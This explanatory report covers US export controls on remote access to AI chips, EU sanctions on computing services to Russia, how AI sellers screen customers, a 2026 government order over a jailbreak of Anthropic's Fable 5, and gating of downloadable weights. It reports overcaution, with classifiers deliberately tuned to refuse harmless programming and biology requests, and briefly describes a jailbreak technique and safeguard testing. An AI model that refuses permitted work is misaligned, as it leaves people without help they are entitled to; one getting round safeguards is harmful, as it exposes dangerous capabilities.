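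Katten points out a conflict between the regulation and its preamble on this exception. Under the regulation, a qualifying data centre doesn't need a licence, but BIS wrote in the preamble that operators serving recommender systems could continue for 90 days and would then need one. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its preamble, so the exception should remain available after 90 days. Katten still advises companies to confirm this before relying on it.

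### What a supplier has to find out

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

For data centres, BIS also requires the KYC checks that a supplier must ask about to cover direct and indirect ownership or control by persons from restricted countries. If the data centre does not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

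These checks cover more companies than the licence requirement, which refers to headquarters and ultimate parents. A Canadian start-up with a Chinese minority investor would need to disclose that investor, but it does not have its headquarters in China or a Chinese ultimate parent. Under the provision's wording, the investor is a reason to investigate the start-up but does not by itself require the data centre to refuse it. However, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes companies under Chinese ownership or control as restricted entities, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS may intend a broad meaning of "ultimate parent" that includes control.

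The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre lawfully buys chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country. The operator then needs a licence even though the chips have not left the building, and whether or not it took part in the original import. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement and keep a record of the warning. They cannot avoid the rule by placing the chips in foreign-made servers, because BIS has removed the usual allowance for products with a small share of American content for suppliers that know of the prohibited use.

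### Existing customers and named countries

The rule also applies to contracts that data centres had already signed. A data centre that was providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before the rule has 90 days to get a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the data centre must have the licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027. A data centre that misses the deadline faces future export restrictions, which could leave it unable to buy more American chips.

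BIS did not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman thinks the phrase probably means more than 12 million TPP, which would match the main licence requirement. WilmerHale points out that BIS also did not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. An operator may therefore have to apply without knowing which part of its service would otherwise be illegal.

BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.24 case by case, and the ordinary licence exceptions are generally unavailable. Case-by-case review makes the most powerful chips somewhat easier to rent than to buy. BIS presumes that it will deny a Chinese company's request to buy a B300, but it has announced no such presumption for a data centre that wants to rent B300s to the same company. How much easier renting is depends on how many licences BIS grants.

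Separate requirements apply to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers these countries more likely to be used as routes to restricted buyers. According to The National Law Review, BIS will consider each country's export controls and cooperation with it when reviewing applications. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that BIS may impose consequences on countries that tolerate evasion.

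Exporters do not need this country licence to supply chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that they file monthly reports on the recipients, the chips and their TPP. The exemption gives American cloud providers in Malaysia an advantage over local ones when they buy chips. It does not allow them to rent those chips to Chinese companies above the limit, because section 744.24 has no exception for American operators.

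The United Arab Emirates' (UAE) position has caused some confusion. Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. A&O Shearman traces the requirement to a separate rule from July 2026 that gave the UAE more favourable treatment, and says that BIS will apply a presumption of approval to licence applications. Mondaq's summary of the 2023 controls already included the UAE among the countries for which exporters needed licences. The July rule probably removed the UAE from the country groups to which the requirement now applies, so BIS had to name it separately to keep the requirement for transactions outside the exception. If so, the control is new for exporters to Malaysia but a relaxed version of an existing one for exporters to the UAE.

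### The older test based on 50 per cent of use

BIS also claims that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. Section 744.23(a)(3), which dates from that year, requires a licence to send advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS interprets this phrase to include cases in which a restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the only or primary remote user of a data centre. A primary user uses more than 50 per cent of the total computing power.

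This test can cover small data centres that the new limit does not. A Chinese company that uses 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s is the primary user, even though its 9.5 million TPP is below the new limit. A provider has to apply both tests, because a Chinese company that uses 1,000 of another data centre's 10,000 H100s has only a tenth of the computing power but exceeds the limit with 15.8 million TPP.

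The disagreement is about past transactions. BIS says the 2023 control was never limited to companies that received the chips or used them on site, and it advises companies that violated the control to disclose this voluntarily. The usual limitation period for US civil penalties is five years, so BIS could still pursue transactions from the first day of the control. Disclosure may reduce the penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence against the company. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before disclosing.

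BIS has a reasonable argument from the wording, because "for" can mean "on behalf of" and would be redundant if it only meant "to". A data centre built entirely to serve one Chinese company also gives that company much of what it would get from owning the chips.

The history of the rules is harder for BIS to explain. In 2009 and 2014, it told cloud providers that the regulations did not cover computing services. When it issued the 2023 rule, it asked the public what further regulation might be needed to stop China from using rented computing power to get around the controls. That question would have been odd if BIS believed the text already covered the largest arrangements of this kind. BIS later supported legislation on the same subject.

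Courts generally expect an agency to give fair notice of what a rule prohibits before punishing anyone for breaking it. A company that had ordered chips through a front and used the whole data centre itself would have trouble claiming that it lacked fair notice. An operator that relied on BIS's published advice and rented out 55 per cent of its capacity would have a much better defence.

### Data centres inside the United States

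Neither test covers ordinary renting from a data centre in the United States. Section 744.24 applies when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, and chips in a US data centre have not left the country. BIS consistently refers to foreign data centres. A Chinese company could therefore rent far more than 758 H100s in the United States without triggering the new licence requirement, according to National Law Review's analysis.

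This is a strange result for a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies. Rental from data centres in the US may be less worrying because the government can more easily investigate them and order them to stop. The more immediate reason is probably that BIS's powers concern exports. The January 2024 proposal on identifying foreign customers would have helped fill the gap, although it would not have banned Chinese customers.

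American providers must still obey sanctions. They generally may not provide any services, including cloud computing, to people and companies whose assets the Treasury has frozen, or to most customers in countries such as Iran and North Korea. These bans have no TPP threshold. If a Chinese company is not under sanctions, a provider may be allowed to serve it from a data center in Virginia but restricted from serving it with the same chips in Johor, Malaysia.

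### Can BIS control a service?

BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the agency control goods, software and technology when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It also gives BIS some power over what Americans do for others, but only in connection with listed concerns such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and foreign military or intelligence services. Renting chips to a Chinese shopping company does not obviously fit any of these.

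BIS avoids this limit by regulating the chip. Its regulations already define a transfer as a change in the end user or end use of an item within the same foreign country. BIS argues that when a data centre begins to serve a restricted company above the threshold, the chips have a new end use, which requires permission. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, BIS calls the control a "logical extension of existing controls".

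WilmerHale doubts that the law clearly allows all of this. In its view, BIS appears to be claiming power over foreign companies' services, contrary to BIS's earlier advice. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed new powers. A court might consider that support evidence against BIS, although agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

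The agency has a stronger legal case for controlling new shipments. Export controls have long depended on what a buyer plans to do with a product, so it can require a seller that sends chips to a data centre to consider that data centre's customers. It is harder to justify controlling an operator that lawfully bought its chips years ago and has only signed a new rental contract. The licence is then in practice permission to provide a service, and the argument for requiring it depends on treating a new customer as a new use of the chip.

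Since 2024, US courts have decided for themselves what unclear statutes mean instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation, which would help a company challenging BIS. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal rules in court. A company would probably have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, or raise the argument in its defence if BIS tried to penalise it. Many foreign operators may not want to try, because they need BIS's permission, or at least its tolerance, to buy their next generation of chips.

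### Early reactions

The public can comment on the rule until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, or 19 January, according to The National Law Review. The dates may differ because the sixtieth day after publication, 18 January, is a federal holiday. BIS can change the rule after reading the comments, but companies must comply in the meantime.

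Chip sellers have responded by refusing more customers than the rule requires, as the first section described, and Tencent expects its next models to be delayed. Lawyers are telling data centre operators to prepare for similar questions from their suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the rule the most significant expansion of advanced-computing export controls under the Trump administration so far, and warns that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to the customer information they now need.

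Katten suggests that operators add contract terms that ban resale to restricted companies and allow audits, suspension and termination. It also advises them to track computing power by customer group across linked sites, and recommends that banks ask about export controls before lending to data centres. A data centre with an uncooperative reseller could therefore have trouble getting chips and loans, even if none of its customers is Chinese.

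Shortly before the US rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia could use these records to check whether an operator's chips are where the operator says they are, but the records would not show who is renting the chips.

Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney published its analysis on 3 December 2026, when the rule had been in force for only two weeks. The rule's practical effect will be clearer after the 17 February deadline, because by then existing data centres will have received licences, ended their contracts or reduced their service to restricted companies.

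### The European Union's ban on services to Russia

The European Union (EU) controls computing services for Russia more directly. Its main law on trade sanctions against Russia is Regulation 833/2014. In October 2022, the EU used it to ban IT consultancy for the Russian government and companies established in Russia. It extended the ban to business management software in December 2023. The nineteenth package of sanctions, adopted on 23 October 2025, added AI services and high-performance computing. AI services include access to models and to platforms for training or running them.

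The EU bans the service itself, so it does not need to treat a rental contract as a transfer of chips. It also sets no minimum amount of computing power, so a provider in Frankfurt may not rent even eight AI chips to a Russian company, though this is far below the American limit. National authorities can authorise exceptions on certain grounds, such as humanitarian work.

The American rule covers more providers than EU sanctions, which apply to people and companies from the EU and to business done within it. An independent data centre in Dubai is normally outside EU sanctions, even if it serves a company in Moscow. But it would need a US licence to give that company access to more than 12 million TPP on Nvidia chips, because Russia is in Country Group D:5.

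The two systems also define the customer differently. The EU's service ban covers companies established in Russia, while BIS goes by where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A Russian group's subsidiary in Serbia would be a restricted customer under the American rule. Under the EU ban, a provider would have to consider whether it was indirectly serving the parent in Russia, since EU law prohibits indirect supply and deliberate circumvention. EU law protects a provider that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the ban. BIS presumes that a supplier knows of a violation when a data centre's operator will not answer its questions, but the EU ban contains no equivalent presumption.

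## How do sellers of hosted models refuse customers?

The seller of a hosted model can reject a single request, close an account or answer with a weaker model. Sellers decide whom to refuse on five main grounds, each of which depends on a different fact:

| Ground for refusal | What the seller has to know | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Where the customer is | Internet address, phone number, billing address |
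| Ownership | Who controls the customer | Company registers, the customer's own statements |
| Verified identity | Who the person is | Identity document, live photograph |
| Purpose | What the customer plans to do | Application form, contract, later monitoring |
| Capability | What a particular request asks for | Automated screening of requests and answers |

Sellers often combine several checks. For example, a security researcher may have to be in a supported country, prove their identity and explain their work before they can use a model's hacking functions.

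### Country and ownership

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a list of places where customers may use their models, and as of 2025 none of the lists included mainland China. OpenAI warns that it may suspend anyone who uses its services, or offers them to others, outside the listed places. In July 2024 it began blocking unlisted places from its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. Google's terms for developers also apply to the developers' own users. A company in Tokyo could therefore break OpenAI's or Google's rules by offering users in Shanghai an app built on that seller's models.

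A company can easily get around a country list by opening a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from China and other unsupported places were doing this. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic banned organisations controlled by owners from those places, wherever the organisations operate. The ban includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions. OpenAI's and Google's lists at the time were based on location.

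Anthropic argued that China can compel its companies to share data or help its intelligence services, even through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic also worried about competition with American and allied companies, and about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The rule protects Anthropic's business as well as national security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly advocated technological sanctions on China.

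Anthropic's rule can exclude companies that the US remote-access rule does not. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30 per cent of a firm in Dublin. Neither is obviously its ultimate parent, so the firm may pass the US rule's headquarters test. But together they own 60 per cent, which appears to be enough for Anthropic to refuse the firm.

Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether it multiplies indirect stakes or tests each link in the chain of ownership. Even if multiplying them put the combined stake in a customer below 50 per cent, Anthropic could still refuse that customer under the broader ban on control, if it found out who the owners were. Customers can hide their owners by using false accounts or relaying their requests through someone else.

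### Identity and purpose

In 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to show an original passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live photograph. Persona, an outside company, collects and stores these, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic may ask for verification when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. OpenAI also asks some users for government identification to confirm that they are eligible, as OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains.

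Identity checks connect an account to a real person and make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. They reveal less about nationality, since driving licences often don't show citizenship. A foreign passport does, but it doesn't show whether the holder is a US permanent resident, and US export law doesn't count permanent residents as foreign persons.

An identity document also doesn't show what the person plans to do, so sellers rely on applications and contract terms for that. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved cybersecurity workers access to models that refuse fewer of their requests. Ordinary models had been refusing requests from many of these workers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and in August 2026 OpenAI introduced a more permissive version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model for defenders it had vetted.

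When reviewing applications for Daybreak, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could improve security for others. Approved users may test only systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI says they may not build Daybreak into products for customers or give third parties access. Without this ban, OpenAI could approve one company and end up serving thousands of people it had never checked.

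Daybreak has two tiers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends that most companies start with Daybreak Blue, which is for defending their own systems. Daybreak Red is for more advanced authorised work and needs separate approval. Individual users had to set up a physical security key by 1 September 2026, which makes it harder for a thief to use an approved account. OpenAI apologised for an error that forced some legitimate users to reapply, with no guarantee that they would regain access.

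Refusing to allow a particular use is riskier for the seller when the customer is a government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude domestic mass surveillance and the control of autonomous weapons. When they failed to agree, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using the models in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

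### Limiting what a model will do

A seller can also offer a powerful model to everyone but withhold its most dangerous functions from most of them. Anthropic at first restricted access to the whole of Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. In April 2026 it gave a preview to 12 American technology and financial companies through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It then added about 40 more US companies in consultation with security agencies.

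Foreign governments and businesses wanted access too. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Because Mythos was a hosted model, Anthropic could withdraw a partner's access after granting it.

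On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for trusted partners, while Fable 5 was for the public and had restrictions on sensitive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry topics (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

Anthropic enforces the cybersecurity restrictions partly with classifiers, here smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them should still reach only harmless functions. As a result, the model also refuses reasonable requests from ordinary programmers.

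OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers can use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. The testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

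Other customers get a version that refuses more. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring are meant to catch requests that the model fails to refuse. OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, though it doesn't explain in its announcement how it rates them.

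When a seller turns off a function for everyone, it doesn't need to know who each customer is. But someone may find a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. If officials stop trusting the safeguards, they may demand that the seller refuse customers instead.

### When a cloud company sells the model

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their own clouds. The customer then has an account with the cloud company, which takes the payment and carries out most of the checks, so the model's developer may know little about the customer. As of 2025, Amazon's model service, Bedrock, did not let model developers see customers' prompts, although Amazon asked first-time users of Anthropic's models how they planned to use them and passed the answers to Anthropic.

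The contract between the developer and the cloud company determines whose terms apply. Customers who use Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock accept both companies' terms. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models under its own rules and was not bound by OpenAI's refusal to serve China. When OpenAI tightened its block on the country in July 2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI models on Azure through data centres outside China.

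Software companies may add another layer by building the model into their products:

| Company | What it usually knows | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its direct customers, and what cloud companies tell it about theirs | Direct accounts, and sales through clouds where its contracts allow |
| Cloud company | The account holder, payments and amount of use | An account, or the model on its own cloud |
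| Software company | The people who use its product | A user's account, or the model within the product |

When people use a model through another company's software, only that company may be able to see who they are. A June 2026 guide in National Law Review warned businesses that foreign employees could reach a restricted model through internal tools or automated agents without logging in to it. Some software switches to a developer's newest model automatically, and an outside supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless its customer intervened.

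### The order of 12 June 2026

According to a source close to Anthropic, the company told the US government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government did not object. The next day, a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated the model's safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, also found a jailbreak and told Anthropic.

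On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon gave this account and said Jassy also stressed his worry about the cyber capabilities of every leading model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. According to Fortune (2026), Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so it is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative.

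Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping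 US Order* (2026).

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic said it shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. Independent reports support this explanation. Stanciuc calls selective enforcement impractical on a cloud service that many customers share, and S&P Global (2026) also attributes the shutdown to the difficulty of telling American users from foreign ones at scale.

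A seller can use an internet address to tell that a user is probably in Lyon, but not that a user in Boston is a French citizen. Even a test that caught 99 per cent of foreign users would miss one million of them if the model had 100 million, and the seller could face penalties for serving those it missed.

With more time, Anthropic could have blocked everyone and readmitted people who proved they were American citizens or permanent residents. But this wouldn't have worked for requests from a company's software, where Anthropic often has no individual user to check. Mythos 5 had the same problem on a smaller scale, because Anthropic had chosen each partner organisation but would also have needed to know the nationality of every employee who used the model.

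A provider can only refuse customers based on what it knows about them. If it lacks a fact on which a rule depends, it will serve some people it should refuse or refuse some it could serve. Heavy penalties make it safer for the provider to refuse too many. Chip sellers made a similar choice when they stopped supplying any cloud company that had Chinese clients.

Better records might still not have kept Fable 5 available. Before sending the order, officials had reportedly asked Anthropic to take the models down, so the loss of American access was close to what they wanted. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, the government might have looked for another way to stop the release.

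### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Officials feared that the jailbreak would give the public access to hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said that officials would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

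There were other reasons for distrust. According to Fortune, Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been urging emergency export controls after the dispute over Anthropic's growing list of Mythos partners and before Fable 5's release.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said BIS did not need other departments to review the letter, and he would not confirm or deny Jassy's involvement.

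Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over such a finding, nearly all new releases of leading models would stop.

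By 30 June, Anthropic had acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model it tried on the same task produced the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

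Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this particular jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, although outsiders would need to repeat it to be sure. It doesn't rule out a worse jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that no safeguard is perfect and uses several layers to make serious jailbreaks difficult and to detect them quickly. Officials may have thought even a small chance of public access to Mythos's abilities was too high. But Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both its old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought better of the safeguards than the order suggested.

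The company also objected to the process. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a law with clear and fair procedures. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, similarly complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. According to a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), the action raised important questions for American competitiveness and future AI development.

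### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for the security concern but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

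Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Such a "deemed export" requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that ordinary use of a hosted model qualifies, because the user sees the model's answer but not its weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

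The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. People can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover object code. This makes it harder to argue that access to a model counts as a release because users could distill it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop other controlled items. But Lutnick's order covered the models themselves and didn't identify any such items.

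On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. In the dispute over the November remote-access rule, BIS bases its authority on the chips in a foreign data centre, but in June it claimed that access to the model was itself an export.

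### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter, which exempted the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement. Anthropic could apply this rule because it only had to check whether an organisation was on the list, and no longer needed to know the nationality of everyone who worked there.

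Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in a letter that the department had evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong users, and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases. The letter didn't mention Fable 5.

On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Customers could use Fable 5 again on Anthropic's own services from 1 July, but those who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer.

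Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also agreed to:

- give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that it can test them before release;
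- share information about significant jailbreaks quickly;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- help develop common security standards for AI companies.

Published accounts don't make clear which of these promises were conditions for lifting the controls. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by DeepLearning.AI, describes the additional safeguards as part of an agreement with the government. It also reports complaints that the relaunched model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding work. Anthropic had acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests. The government had replaced a ban on foreign users with a narrower limit on what everyone could do, which also hindered American programmers.

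The episode also affected OpenAI. At the White House's request, it first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, then more widely in July. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to models up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose early users. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to take part. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's release if they don't follow the voluntary route.

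## Can anyone be refused a model that can be downloaded?

A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so the best time to refuse someone is before the first download. After that, refusal works only if users obey the licence or need something the developer can still withhold.

### Why weights are harder to control than chips

Unlike someone who ships chips to China, someone who sends a file of model weights there still has the file, and the recipient can copy it again. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for controlling weights, warning that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly.

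That is only a slight exaggeration. The largest version of LLaMA, a model that Meta shared with researchers in 2023, has 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 130 gigabytes (GB), which takes about 17 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Four things that an AI supplier can provide differ in how much control the supplier keeps:

| What the customer gets | Can the customer copy it? | Can the supplier measure its use? | Can the supplier trace it? | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
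|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip | No | It can count sales, but rarely sees what the chip does | By serial number, unless the buyer hides or resells it | Not usually, though it can refuse repairs and later orders |
| An hour of rented computing | No, but the customer keeps the results | Yes, by chips and time | To an account | Yes, for any time not yet used |
| A query to a hosted model | The answer, but not the model | Yes, for every request | To an account | Yes, from the next request |
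| A set of weights | Yes, without limit | It can count downloads from its own page, but not later copies | Rarely, after the first download | No |

Cloud providers and sellers of hosted models can close an account if they gave access to the wrong customer, but a developer that releases weights has to choose the right recipients the first time. It could hide a different mark in each recipient's copy to find out who leaked the model, but this would not recover the file.

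Customer checks also have to be much more reliable for weights than for chips. Suppose 1,000 approved customers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of passing on what they receive, independently of one another. If they buy equal numbers of chips, the expected loss is a thousandth of the chips. If they download weights, one leak can supply everybody, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

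The same customer checks would keep almost all the chips where they belong, yet would probably fail to contain the weights.

### Asking before downloading

Hugging Face, which Nvidia said in September 2026 it was buying, hosts more than two million models. Anyone can download most of them for free, but a developer can "gate" a model so that people have to request access.

Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains how the site handles requests for access to these models. By default, the site approves requests automatically once users agree to share their username and email address. A developer that wants to choose its users has to switch to manual approval. It can also ask for details such as the user's company, country and planned use. The site grants access to individuals, so a researcher's approval doesn't extend to the rest of their university.

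The developer decides whether to grant access. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a forum discussion about one of Meta's later models, a user explains that Hugging Face generally does not intervene. Developers can withdraw approval at any time without notice, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains how to do this for a whole collection of models at once. Withdrawing approval only prevents further downloads from the site.

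Developers can also block users in the European Union (EU), whom the site identifies by internet address. The setting is meant for models whose licences prohibit distribution there, and it works only if the model is gated. Users can avoid the block by connecting through a server outside the EU. To exclude users in other countries, a developer can ask applicants where they are, but applicants who expect to be refused may lie.

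Some refused users have complained in public. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart gave their affiliation as Harbin Institute of Technology in China and said that their request for Meta's SAM 3 or SAM 3.1, models that pick out objects in images, had failed. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, liangzi001 described themselves as an independent developer in China and said they had received no reason. The institute is on the BIS Entity List, which might explain the first refusal but not the second. Neither post establishes that Meta refused the user because of their country.

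A user who is refused a model may be able to find another copy on the same site within a few minutes. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone waiting for access to Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models was advised to look for ungated copies, such as those uploaded by Unsloth, a company that makes tools for adapting models.

### Excluding people by licence

A licence can exclude users without any technical barrier. Tencent (2025) released an image model, Hunyuan Image 3.0, under a licence that does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The licence gives people there no permission to use the model, even if they can download it.

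Such a licence may deter people who want to obey it. Arunderan wrote in *Hunyuan License?* that they lived in the EU and did not know whether they could publish or sell videos made with an earlier Tencent model, whose licence had the same exclusion. A company with a legal department would probably avoid the model, but a fraudster has less reason to worry about a copyright claim from Tencent.

Other licences prohibit particular uses. The best known are Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), which can ban activities such as unlawful surveillance. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that 0.54 per cent of model pages on Hugging Face used an OpenRAIL licence, one type of RAIL, in September 2022. By 2025, RAILs covered 12.1 per cent of models, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025). Ordinary open-source licences, which don't restrict who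 may use a model or for what purpose, covered 61.5 per cent.

Licence restrictions often disappear as people adapt a model and build it into products. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of cases where a model was built into an application, the new licence dropped restrictive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found the same tendency among models adapted from other models. People often gave versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama more permissive licences than the originals had.

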